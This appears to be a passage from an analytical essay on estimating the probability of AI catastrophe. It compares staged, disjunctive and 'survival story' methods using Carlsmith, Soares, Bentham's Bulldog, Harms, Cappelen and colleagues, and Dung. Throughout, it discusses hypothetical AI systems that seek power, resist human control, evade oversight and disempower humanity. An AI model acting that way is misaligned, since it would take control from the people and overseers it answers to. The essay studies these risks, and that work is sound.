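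Carlsmith's warning that a short argument can hide a conjunction still applies. If people were told to stop listing stages, they would have to rely on their overall impressions. Such impressions led Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters to rate an invasion of Poland together with a rupture of diplomatic relations as more likely than the rupture alone.

Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy, which gave Kaufman a personal reason to reply. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that a later technology can revive them. For it to work, society has to survive, the company storing the body has to stay in business, and someone has to develop and use a way to revive people.

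Kaufman answers that his figures were conditional. His estimate of the chance that the company fails, for example, assumed that society had not collapsed. He accepts that it is hard to fully imagine a world where several surprising things have happened, and that people should therefore take staged estimates less seriously. But he did try to imagine such worlds. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating a person's brain would cost too much, because a society that could scan brains would probably have cheap and powerful computers.

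He couldn't find any alternative routes that mattered. He gave less than a 0.1% chance that doctors would repair and revive the frozen body instead of scanning the brain, because the chemicals that protect the tissue are so toxic.

Kaufman concedes more about middling probabilities. The first version of his estimate had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. Four such categories at 30% each would give about the same result, since 0.7⁴ is about 0.24. He recommends checking for contradictions. For example, someone might give 50% to going to war, 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China. These figures are consistent only if a war with one country would always mean a war with the other. Anyone who doesn't believe that has to change at least one of them.

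He also denies that he was looking for a low answer. He had hoped that cryonics would work and had decided in advance how high the probability must be for him to sign up. Setting that threshold beforehand doesn't make the factors accurate, but it kept him from moving the threshold after seeing the result.

Kaufman defends the method in general with an example from business. Companies routinely estimate, in steps, what share of the people who see an advertisement will buy something. If 40% of visitors to a website look at a product, 25% of those put it in their basket, and half of those pay, then 5% of visitors buy it. Kaufman says such estimates work fairly well, and much better than guessing the final figure directly.

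This example shows that multiplication works when the factors are reliable. A company can count thousands of customers at each step, and its figures are conditional because the people it counts at the last step have already passed the earlier ones. No comparable data exist on how often civilisations that built a superintelligence then failed to control it. Kaufman's other argument applies better to this case. Thinking through the steps makes people notice obstacles they would otherwise overlook, which is useful even if the final probability is unreliable.

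### A five-stage estimate of AI doom

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog disagreed in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. He listed five points at which the catastrophe could be averted and gave each a probability, assuming it had not been averted earlier.

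| What has to happen for doom | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary training does not make them safe | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| More sophisticated methods of alignment fail too | 0.3 | 0.081 |
| No near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 0.8 | 0.026 |

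The product is 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog does not find this reassuring and compares the risk to riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old who has never driven before. The book's title is a conditional claim, so the first row has no bearing on whether it is true. Without that row the product is 2.9%, still far below the near-certainty expressed in the book.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He wrote that he had conditioned explicitly at each stage and that his stages differ from Silver's. In his view, Trump was very likely to pass the remaining stages once he had passed three, but it is still far from guaranteed that everyone dies if people build misaligned agents and have no near misses. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of failing to multiply when an argument needs many things to be true.

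The contrast with Silver's estimate is partly right. Trump's popularity with voters affected all six of its stages. Whether an AI can be aligned is a technical question, and whether governments would ban it after a disaster is a political one, so learning the answer to the first should only slightly change an estimate of the second. But the two alignment stages are much more closely related, and together they multiply the estimate by 0.09, which reduces it more than any other part does.

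Max Harms, who researches alignment at MIRI, replied that Bentham's Bulldog had committed all three of the faults Yudkowsky described. He agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but thought that saying "this is conditional on the earlier stages" doesn't ensure that the numbers are actually conditional.

Harms's most specific evidence concerns those two alignment stages. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the LessWrong version of his reply, he points out that the reasons for optimism at the third stage repeat those from the second. For example, developers can train an AI in many different environments and read the notes in which it reasons before answering. But the third stage applies only if such measures have already been tried without success, so they can't count in its favour again. Harms asks why the two stages aren't a single stage at which alignment succeeds with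 a probability of 91%.

Bentham's Bulldog's figures imply a 91% chance that people will align a superintelligence by one means or another, since 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. If someone had asked him for that probability directly, he might have said 91%, or he might have said 70% again. Using 70% for the merged stage raises the total from 2.6% to 8.6%. A person who gives different answers to the merged and divided questions has to work out which one reflects their evidence.

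Harms's criticism of the second stage is weaker. He assumed Bentham's Bulldog was relying on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate an AI's answers, and objected that companies now depend on it less. A commenter replied that Bentham's Bulldog had used the name as shorthand for current methods in general, and Harms accepted that much of his criticism might then fail. But this broader reading makes the double counting worse, because if the second stage covers all current methods, the optimism at the third must depend on methods that nobody has developed yet.

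People also disagree about what to do when a stage is hard to judge. Bentham's Bulldog suggested falling back on an outside view, an estimate from general experience instead of the details of the case. He wrote that someone who found the details too difficult might give each of the five stages 50% and would end up with 1/32, or about 3%, close to his own figure.

But that agreement comes from the number of steps. If the two alignment stages were merged, the same person would say 50% four times and get 6%. They would get 0.1% with ten stages and 50% with one, though they know equally little in each case. Harms is right that nobody can rely on general experience halfway through a list of imagined and very specific situations, because nobody has experience of worlds in which alignment has already failed twice.

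As alternative routes to catastrophe, Harms mentions people misusing AI, a gradual loss of human influence, and dangers nobody has thought of. Bentham's Bulldog had already given about 8% to extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI in ways other than misalignment, so the 2.6% was not his estimate of all the dangers. He had also considered adding a factor for the chance that humanity survives for some reason he hadn't thought of, which would have lowered the total, but decided against it.

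### When pessimists multiply

Most accusations of the multiple-stage fallacy target people who think a catastrophe is unlikely. But survival can also be split into stages, and then the same habits make doom look likely. Harms himself gives the example of humanity surviving superintelligence for the next hundred years, which requires surviving it in 2026, then in 2027 given that it survived 2026, and so on. Someone asked about 2093 might say that they know little about that year but that 99% feels reasonable. If they say the same about every year, the probability of surviving the century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the probability of doom is about 63%.

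To get a 10% risk over the century, the person would have to give each year about a 99.9% chance of passing without catastrophe. Hardly anyone has an opinion about 2093 precise enough to choose between 99% and 99.9%, but the choice moves the risk from 63% to 10%. The person has also failed to condition each year's estimate on humanity having survived the earlier years. If humanity had lived alongside superintelligence for 67 years by 2093, people would know a great deal about how dangerous it was, and the yearly risk might have fallen almost to zero.

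In the LessWrong dialogue, a sceptic makes the same charge against a common argument for doom. The pessimist argues that engineers can test and correct an AI while it is weaker than humans, but that perhaps two dozen things change once it is stronger. He adds that even if the engineers foresee and prepare for most of these changes, some of their solutions will fail at the first real attempt, and they will not get a second. The sceptic replies that the argument splits success into 24 required steps, and asks why the steps should be independent.

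The sceptic imagines someone using the same reasoning to prove that nobody could build a program that paints pleasing pictures, because it would have to get hands, birds, composition and colour combinations right, and would surely fail at one of them. Such programs exist because a single learning process improved all of these abilities together. A long list of requirements is therefore weak evidence of difficulty when one cause can satisfy many of them, though the comparison doesn't establish that alignment is such a case. Developers of image generators could also release a bad version and try again, which the pessimist says developers can't do with a superintelligence.

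The commenter who defended the chain rule suggested evidence that would help settle the matter. If developers notice and fix each problem only after it appears, their record gives little reason to expect them to prevent the next one. If they have repeatedly prevented problems, or if the system never develops any, the later steps deserve higher probabilities. In both cases the early steps change the estimate for the later ones, and a pessimist who multiplies probabilities has to allow for this as much as an optimist does.

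Harms also used the method to challenge the fourth stage, in which a near miss leads people to shut the AI down. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, he lists five things that must happen: the AI does something frightening, people notice, they unite to stop it, they win, and they ban the technology more or less permanently. If each has an 80% chance, the probability of a shutdown is 33% instead of 60%, and the total risk rises from 2.6% to 4.4%.

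A commenter objected that the case for doom is a conjunction, so the case against it is a disjunction. That is correct, but it doesn't answer Harms, because a shutdown is one of several routes to safety and itself requires several steps. Both sides can therefore lower the probability they dispute by dividing the path to that outcome into more steps. The probabilities of doom and survival must still add up to 1, so anyone who lowers one this way should check what the result implies about the other.

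### Do staged estimates come out too low?

Yudkowsky's charge is partly a psychological claim, which researchers could test without waiting to see whether the forecast events occur. They could ask one group of forecasters for the probability of an event directly, and another for the probability of each of its stages, given the earlier ones. If the products of the stage probabilities were regularly lower than the direct estimates, the method would be affecting the answer. If a third group, given the same event divided into twice as many stages, arrived at even lower products, the number of stages would be the cause.

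Researchers would need outcomes to find out which method is more *accurate*. Suppose they collected 100 unrelated events with staged estimates of 2%. If the estimates were right, about two of the events would happen, and the chance of six or more would be about 1.5%. If the true probability were 12%, as in the corrected version of Silver's forecast, the chance of six or more would be about 98%. Researchers could therefore distinguish the two probabilities well with a hundred cases, but not with a single case such as Trump's nomination, particularly one that critics chose because the forecast had failed.

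The participants in this debate offer nothing close to such a collection. Yudkowsky gave two examples, Silver's forecast and Kaufman's cryonics estimate, and nobody will know for a long time whether the cryonics estimate was too low. Kaufman asked his readers for more cases of success or failure. Seven years later, the LessWrong post that defended the charge noted that people often say staged estimates have tended to be too low, but that its author had found no good evidence for this.

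One commenter on that post tried to prove the point by calculation. The commenter assumed that an estimator has a 90% chance of not setting the first factor too low, 80% for the second, and 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the rest, because each is harder to judge than the last. The chance of avoiding an underestimate at all six stages is then 8%. But this calculation also multiplies six moderate probabilities to get a small one, which is the method the post criticizes. The percentages are also invented, and a factor that is too high can cancel one that is too low, so the product can be accurate even if some factors are not.

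Direct estimates of the risk from AI don't settle the question either. A commenter on Harms's reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, cited a large 2024 survey of AI experts that gave a median probability of doom of 5%, and said that expert forecasters put it below 1%. The staged figure of 2.6% lies between them. Some people Bentham's Bulldog respects give much higher figures, from about 10% to a third. Since nobody knows the true probability, these comparisons show only that a staged estimate need not be lower than a direct one.

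The experiments on fault trees and medical diagnoses indirectly support the charge, since they show that how someone divides a question can change the answer. But most of these experiments divided an event into alternative possibilities, which tends to raise the total probability people assign to it. The claim that dividing an event into required steps lowers that total still rests mainly on arithmetic, a plausible account of how people choose numbers, and Silver's forecast.

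## Several routes to one outcome

A long list of stages makes an outcome improbable only if the outcome needs all of them. People who expect a catastrophe from AI often say that it doesn't need them all, because things can go badly in many ways and any one of them is enough. In their view, the argument for catastrophe is therefore disjunctive, and each further route makes catastrophe more probable.

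### The probability of at least one route

The easiest way to calculate this probability is to find the chance that none of the routes happens and subtract it from 1. If the routes are independent, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose a flood, an earthquake, internal erosion, mishandled pumps, and a landslide into the reservoir each have a 0.1 probability of destroying an old dam over the next fifty years. If these five failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. Adding the five probabilities gives 0.5, which is right only if no two of the failures could happen together.

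The routes may also overlap because they share a cause. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the dam is badly built. Each route then has a probability of 0.42 if it is and 0.02 if it isn't, which still averages 0.1. But the failures are now concentrated in the case of the bad dam:

P(at least one) = 0.2 × (1 − 0.58⁵) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.98⁵) ≈ 0.26

A shared cause makes it more likely that several things all go wrong, as with the neglectful power company, but less likely that at least one of them does. The table gives the results for different numbers of routes.

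| Number of routes, each at 0.1 | Lowest possible | With the shared cause | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 1 |

Another formula works however the routes are related. It counts each route only in the cases where the earlier ones have not happened. For two routes, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A).

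### Soares's list of things that must go right

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares applied this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He argued that survival requires a long chain of events, in reply to readers who thought he was predicting an improbable chain leading to ruin. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AGI above 90% within our lifetimes.

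His list of what has to go right has about sixteen items. Some plan for using AGI has to be able to prevent a catastrophe. A leading organisation has to know the plan, accept it and have enough time to carry it out, and governments must not obstruct it. Researchers have to foresee every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before there is an AGI to study. Inside the organisation, managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones, staff have to notice warning signs, and nobody must leak the technology.

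Soares calls this a toy model and gives no probabilities for the items. If survival requires all sixteen, and each has on average about an 87% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of survival is only about 10%. So a person can be fairly hopeful about every item and still expect ruin. Soares also notes that some items can make up for others, since a very good technical solution might work even in a badly run organisation.

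He anticipates the objection that he is committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agrees that the items are correlated, mainly because a humanity generally competent enough to solve one of these problems could probably solve others. However many items he adds, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. But he thinks this chance is small, and cites the US government's response to COVID-19 as evidence.

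Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 0.1 chance of being highly competent about AGI. If it is, each of the 16 items goes right with probability 0.99. Otherwise, each goes right with probability 0.7. The chance of survival is then 0.1 × 0.99¹⁶ + 0.9 × 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.09. Doubling the list to 32 items lowers this only to 0.07, but raising the chance of high competence to 0.5 increases it to 0.43. If Soares is right about the correlation, his conclusion depends much more on his view of human competence than on the number of ways to fail.

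A commenter called titotal pointed out that the argument assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, which Soares treats as nearly certain but does not list as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, answered that human intelligence is easy to surpass. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which overtook some 2,500 years of human play at the board game Go after about 72 hours of practice against itself. He called this a strong hint about science and engineering, not a proof.

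MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) supports the same premise with a disjunctive argument. An AGI that can do science might be faster than humans, better at mathematics or superior in one of several other ways, and any one of these advantages would be enough for it to outperform them quickly. This is a good reason to expect AI to become better than people at science. To conclude that AI could also defeat humanity, we need a further premise about what scientific ability can achieve against people who already control the world's factories, computers and armies.

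On LessWrong, one reader objected that listing ways to fail can't justify near-certainty. Anyone could list ways a perpetual motion machine might break down, but people are sure nobody will build one because the laws of physics rule out every design, including those no one has imagined. No such law rules out surviving AGI, and something outside Soares's model might prevent the catastrophe.

Another commenter replied that deep learning had less than a 5% chance of stalling for decades, regulation less than a 10% chance of preventing doom in time, and alignment less than a 10% chance of turning out to be easy. The chance that at least one of these happens is therefore below 25%, whether or not they are independent. The commenter agreed that a probability of doom above 95% was unjustified, but thought one above 50% was defensible.

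### Is each route enough by itself?

*P(doom|AGI) is high* (2023) makes a similar argument with fewer parts. It argues that alignment has four unsolved components, and that an approach which shows promise on one or two leaves the others unsolved. In the comments, the author lists them as outer alignment (specifying the right goal), inner alignment (getting the AI to adopt it), preventing misuse, and coordination in a world with many powerful actors. The essay concludes that doom is the default, with a probability of about 90% once AGI exists.

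One commenter asked what the separate routes were supposed to be and, as an example of a proper answer, adapted an argument from Soares's review of Carlsmith's report. In the adapted version, humanity will be dead by 2070 if any of these is true: there are less than 20 years to prepare for AGI, alignment is not "pretty easy", or the research culture is not competent about alignment.

For the argument to be disjunctive, each route has to lead to doom even if the other two problems are absent. The first route therefore assumes that humanity will probably die out if it has less than 20 years, even if alignment is pretty easy and competent people are working on it. Defending this assumption requires several more premises, such as that competent researchers would still fail in the time available, that an AI's values would by default leave no room for human survival, and that it would aggressively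 seek power. The commenter called this "A Conjunctive Case for the Disjunctive Case for Doom".

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that each of the three conditions has an independent probability of 0.7. The chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.3³, or about 0.97. If any one of them is enough for doom, the probability of doom is also 0.97. But suppose doom has a probability of 0.3 when exactly one condition holds, 0.6 when two do and 0.9 when all three do:

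P(doom) = 0.3 × 0.189 + 0.6 × 0.441 + 0.9 × 0.343 ≈ 0.63

The essay's author replied that humanity might have only two years, and that none of the four problems is close to being solved. Both points make the conditions more likely, and a shorter deadline also makes it more plausible that lack of time is enough for doom. But a problem can remain unsolved without leading to doom. The author also said that a critic has to refute every route, but that is true only once someone has shown that each route is sufficient.

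A LessWrong post combined both structures. It argued that doom from any one AGI project is conjunctive, because the system must have goals that give it a reason to take over, its developers must fail to align it, it must gain access to resources, and it must be powerful enough to win. For the first project, the post gave these steps conditional probabilities of 0.35, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.8, which multiply to 5.25%. But there will be many projects, and a disaster in any one of them is enough. If 20 projects each carried an independent risk of 5.25%, the total risk would be 66%. The post put the total at about 25%, on the assumption that outcomes are correlated and that each project's risk falls as developers gain experience.

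### Many weak routes

The multiple-stage fallacy has a counterpart for disjunctive arguments. Suppose someone lists 20 ways that AI could destroy humanity, and a listener gives each one a probability of 5% because that feels like the lowest number a cautious person could choose. If the routes are independent, the combined probability is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the correct figure for each is 0.5%, the combined probability is less than 10%. People also tend to overrate possibilities when they consider them one by one, as the doctors in Tel Aviv did.

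An EA Forum post called this a "reverse multiple-stage fallacy". Its author had rarely seen anyone do the calculation. More often, people just say that the case for an outcome is disjunctive and let listeners assume that the total probability is high, so nobody can check whether each route deserves the weight it is given.

A long list can also be misleading if people assume they can close off each route separately. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure against one danger may increase another. For example, restricting powerful AI to governments and trusted groups could reduce misuse but also help a few people concentrate power. Suppose such a restriction lowers the risk from misuse from 0.10 to 0.02 and raises the risk from concentrated power from 0.05 to 0.12. If only one of the two disasters can happen, the total risk falls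 only from 0.15 to 0.14, although someone who considered misuse alone would think the restriction had removed most of the danger.

### The same event in either form

A comment on *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* calls the question a false dichotomy. Any claim built from simpler true-or-false claims can be written as a disjunction of conjunctions or as a conjunction of disjunctions. The comment relies on De Morgan's laws, two rules of logic that turn "and" into "or" when a claim is negated:

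not (A and B and C) = (not A) or (not B) or (not C)

not (A or B or C) = (not A) and (not B) and (not C)

In the original dam dispute, the dam fails by the flood route if a large flood comes (A), the water tops the dam (B) and the dam breaches (C). It survives that route if no large flood comes, *or* the water stays below the crest, *or* the dam holds. The engineer gave A, B and C conditional probabilities of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.5, so failure has a probability of 0.05. Survival can be calculated by counting each way to survive only when the earlier ones have failed:

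P(survival) = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.95

The two calculations agree because they describe the same possibilities. Failure by this route is conjunctive and survival is disjunctive.

When there is more than one route to failure, failure can also be written as either a disjunction or a conjunction. Let F be a flood, W a dam too weak to withstand it, and P a failure through the pumps. The dam fails if "(F and W) or P" is true, which is logically the same as "(F or P) and (W or P)". The first version looks like two separate dangers and the second like two conditions that must both be met, but the probability of failure is the same.

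The question of whether a catastrophe is "really" disjunctive has no useful answer, but the probabilities in one form of the argument can be much easier to estimate than those in another. A good form has parts that people can judge separately. For example, engineers can study how often floods reach a certain height without deciding whether the dam will fail. Soares's list includes "one organisation is several years ahead of its rivals", which evidence about companies could help people judge. It also includes "Researchers perceive every lethal problem in time", which is much harder to separate from whether alignment will succeed.

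The parts also have to cover all the ways the outcome could happen, or the estimator must allow for the rest, just as the engineer had to add the pump route to the flood route. Someone who lists some dangers and ignores others has assumed that every unlisted case turns out fine. Listing only some of the ways to survive has the opposite effect, because it assumes that every unlisted case ends in catastrophe. Either way, the estimator has adopted a default because of how the list was framed, without any evidence for it.

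Greg_Colbourn (2023), in *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, noticed that discussions of AI were splitting between people who treated doom as the default and people who treated survival as the default. *P(doom|AGI) is high* criticised Carlsmith for first assuming that humanity will be fine and then listing what has to go wrong.

*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* defends pessimism as the default. If a company's head of software security thinks its system is almost certainly insecure, hearing that nobody fully understands the system is no comfort, because a system that its own engineers don't understand is probably insecure. The comparison works if AGI resembles software under attack. A commenter on the essay mentioned other uncertainties, including whether anyone can or will build a godlike AI and whether very powerful AIs might be easy to align. Those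 uncertainties do lower the probability of doom.

### Survival stories

Colbourn asked people who put the risk from AGI at 1–10% what they thought would happen in the other 90–99% of cases. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne turn this question into a method. Their starting argument has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two ways for each to fail. It calls these four scenarios survival stories.

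- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI does not destroy humanity, because its goals prevent it from doing so.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

The estimates cover a few thousand years. "Destruction" includes extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, but not AI merely holding political power.

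Cappelen and colleagues find problems with every story. Continuing investment could end a technical plateau, as could AI that improves itself. Even human-level AI could be dangerous if millions of copies ran the economy and weapons systems. Critics doubt that today's methods can produce an AI that plans well, but Cappelen and colleagues think this doubt is more relevant to the next few decades than to the next few thousand years.

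A cultural plateau requires agreement that AI is too dangerous to develop, but each country or company has a reason to continue when others stop. An accident might persuade people to ban the research. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but deaths from cars and air pollution have not led to bans on either.

Alignment requires only that AIs have no reason to destroy people, but competing with people for resources or resisting human control could give them one. An AI that ignored people and left for space would not end the danger, because companies would go back to building more useful AIs.

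Oversight relies on people and safety devices that sometimes fail, and it has to work for a very long time. If the risk of a fatal failure were one in a thousand each year, and the years were independent, the chance of lasting 3,000 years would be about 5%. A survival story can therefore depend on a long conjunction of events, just as a route to doom can.

To estimate the probability of doom, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that the stories fail, each on the supposition that the earlier ones have failed:

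P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | no plateau) × P(oversight fails | no plateau and alignment fails)

They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins. Humanity survives as soon as one lands heads, so it is destroyed only if all four land tails. If each story fails with probability 0.9, the probability of doom is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If each fails with probability 0.5, it is about 0.06. The table gives the chance that each story *succeeds* for five imaginary estimators.

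| Estimator | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Probability of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0001 |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.66 |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5%, because the problems they found make the strong optimist's figures unreasonable. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance would need to be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the risk no higher than 5%, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

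Two of their figures need correcting. They put the probability of doom at roughly 24% to 81% for an estimator who gives each story a chance of between 0.05 and 0.25. The lower figure should be 32%, because 0.75⁴ is about 0.32. They also say that the strong optimist thinks survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio of the pessimist's probability of doom to the optimist's. The optimist's probability of survival, 0.9999, is only about three times the pessimist's, 0.34.

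The conclusion also depends on the number of stories, just as Bentham's Bulldog's total depended on the number of stages. Adding a fifth story at 0.5 would halve the moderate optimist's 6%.

### Upper and lower bounds

Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, admires the method but thinks it can overestimate the risk because it may leave out ways to survive. His example is a "multipolar" world with many superhuman AIs, some or all of them misaligned. If one tried to seize control, the others might stop it, and they might find it too hard to coordinate to seize control together. He thinks the same obstacles may be why no human has caused an existential catastrophe so far. Cappelen and colleagues had treated such a world as a special case of oversight, but humans might not be overseeing anything in it.

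An estimator could add a story called "humanity survives in some other way", so that the list covers everything by definition. Dung replies that nobody can estimate the probability of that story without some idea of what it contains. Likewise, counting multipolar worlds as part of the oversight story helps only if the estimator thought about them when assigning that story a probability.

He therefore treats the result as an upper bound on the probability of doom. The usual method starts from stories of destruction, such as a misaligned AI taking power or a terrorist using AI to make a weapon. It gives a lower bound, since it may leave out other ways humanity could be destroyed. Dung suggests using both methods. If misalignment destroys humanity with probability 0.10, and misuse does so with probability 0.05 when misalignment does not, the lower bound is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145. If the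 survival stories give an upper bound of 0.40, the probability of doom should lie between 0.145 and 0.40. If the lower bound exceeded the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is in principle an upper bound, and they are happy to add multipolar worlds as a fifth story. They are not sure such worlds are safer. Aligned and misaligned AIs might agree to divide the available resources, leaving humanity a share, but they might also fight, and the misaligned ones might be stronger.

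They doubt that their original figure was much too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list could omit something, but if he doesn't come, the reason will probably be on it. This works for parties because people know from experience why guests stay away. Nobody has comparable experience of civilisations surviving superintelligence, so the chance of an unlisted reason is much harder to judge.

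According to the reply, the party method is also reliable only if the individual risks are estimated correctly, and this condition matters as much as the missing stories. Doom requires every survival story to fail, so its probability can't exceed the true probability that they all fail, but it can exceed an estimate of that probability. Suppose each of the four stories has a 0.8 chance of failing, given that the earlier ones failed, and doom has a 0.9 chance of happening if they all fail. The probability of doom is then 0.8⁴ × 0.9, or about 0.37. Someone who guesses 0.6 for each failure gets an "upper bound" of 0.6⁴, or about 0.13.

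A lower bound can go wrong in the same way. If a story of destruction has five steps whose true conditional probabilities are each 0.6, its probability is about 0.08, but someone who guesses 0.8 for each step gets 0.33. Dung's argument shows that missing stories bias the two methods in opposite directions, but either method can still give a wrong estimate if the probabilities used in it are wrong.

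Using ranges is safer, but it makes the answer much less precise. An estimator who gives each survival story a chance of between 0.05 and 0.25 has to use the higher failure rate, 0.95, for the upper bound, which is then 0.81. If they also put each of five steps to destruction between 0.5 and 0.8, the lower bound is 0.5⁵, or 0.03. They can conclude only that the risk is between 3% and 81%.

Averaging estimates at the wrong step can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the pessimist and the strong optimist in the table are equally likely to be right. Averaging their figures for each story and then multiplying gives 0.06, but averaging their final answers gives the correct 0.33. The results differ because the same estimator is right about all four stories, so which estimator is right is a shared factor, like the neglectful power company.

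Dung's test for a conflict between the bounds is still useful, as long as both bounds cover the same kind of catastrophe over the same period. A lower bound for the next 3,000 years could exceed an upper bound for this century without contradicting it. But passing the test is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because a person who is too optimistic about everything will probably set both bounds too low.

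### Who has to prove what?

Cappelen and colleagues say their approach puts the burden of proof on people who doubt the risk. Critics usually call a story of destruction speculative and stop there. Asking them for a survival story makes them explain how humanity will survive, and their explanation may be just as speculative.

Dung instead thinks the approach shows that the burden of proof does not fall on one side alone. He thinks it is hard to argue convincingly for either doom or survival, so neither side should assume by default that its view is true.

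*P(doom|AGI) is high* argues that AI companies should have to prove that their products will not cause a global catastrophe. It also offers up to $1,000 for a detailed technical argument that the probability of doom given AGI is 10% or less. A commenter called this an isolated demand for rigour because there was no detailed technical argument that the probability was above 10% either.

These claims concern two different questions. Dung is right on the question of what to believe. The probabilities of doom and survival add up to 1, so a weak argument for one is not by itself a reason to be confident in the other. A pessimist's failure to describe the disaster, or a sceptic's failure to describe how humanity will survive, does not show that the opposite outcome will happen.

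Who should have to produce evidence before acting is a separate question. An agency could forbid filling a new reservoir until engineers have made a case that the dam is safe, even if it expects most new dams to hold. People can demand a similar case from AI companies without believing that doom is likely, if they think the possible harm is large enough and the companies are best placed to investigate it.

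## A six-premise estimate examined

In a 2021 report, Joseph Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of six premises in an argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and multiplied them to get about 5%. Reviewers who substituted their own probabilities got results from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Nearly all of them used the same six premises, so readers can see which ones they disagree about.

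### The premises and their product

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* starts from the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, information or control. A capable AI system with the wrong goals would therefore have a reason to take power from people and keep it. Carlsmith limits the argument to what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

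| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.21 |
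| High-impact failure | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

Carlsmith's main doubt about incentives is that collections of specialised programs might be able to do many tasks without a system that plans and understands power. On alignment difficulty, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it will meet, and he expects testing to expose many of those where it would not. If alignment turns out to be this difficult, he thinks less careful developers will deploy risky systems anyway and put pressure on the rest to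 follow. He is less sure about disempowerment, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of losing control of the world.

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the product ran from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Inputs don't have to be extreme to produce such a range, since the product of six equal factors is about 1% if each is 0.46 and about 40% if each is 0.86.

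He had two further doubts, which he tried to allow for roughly in the numbers. The whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such predictions were usually wrong. Most of the people he discussed the subject with were also unusually worried about it, which could have biased his estimate upward.

The product is a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity even if nobody had a strong incentive to, or someone might deploy one by accident. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

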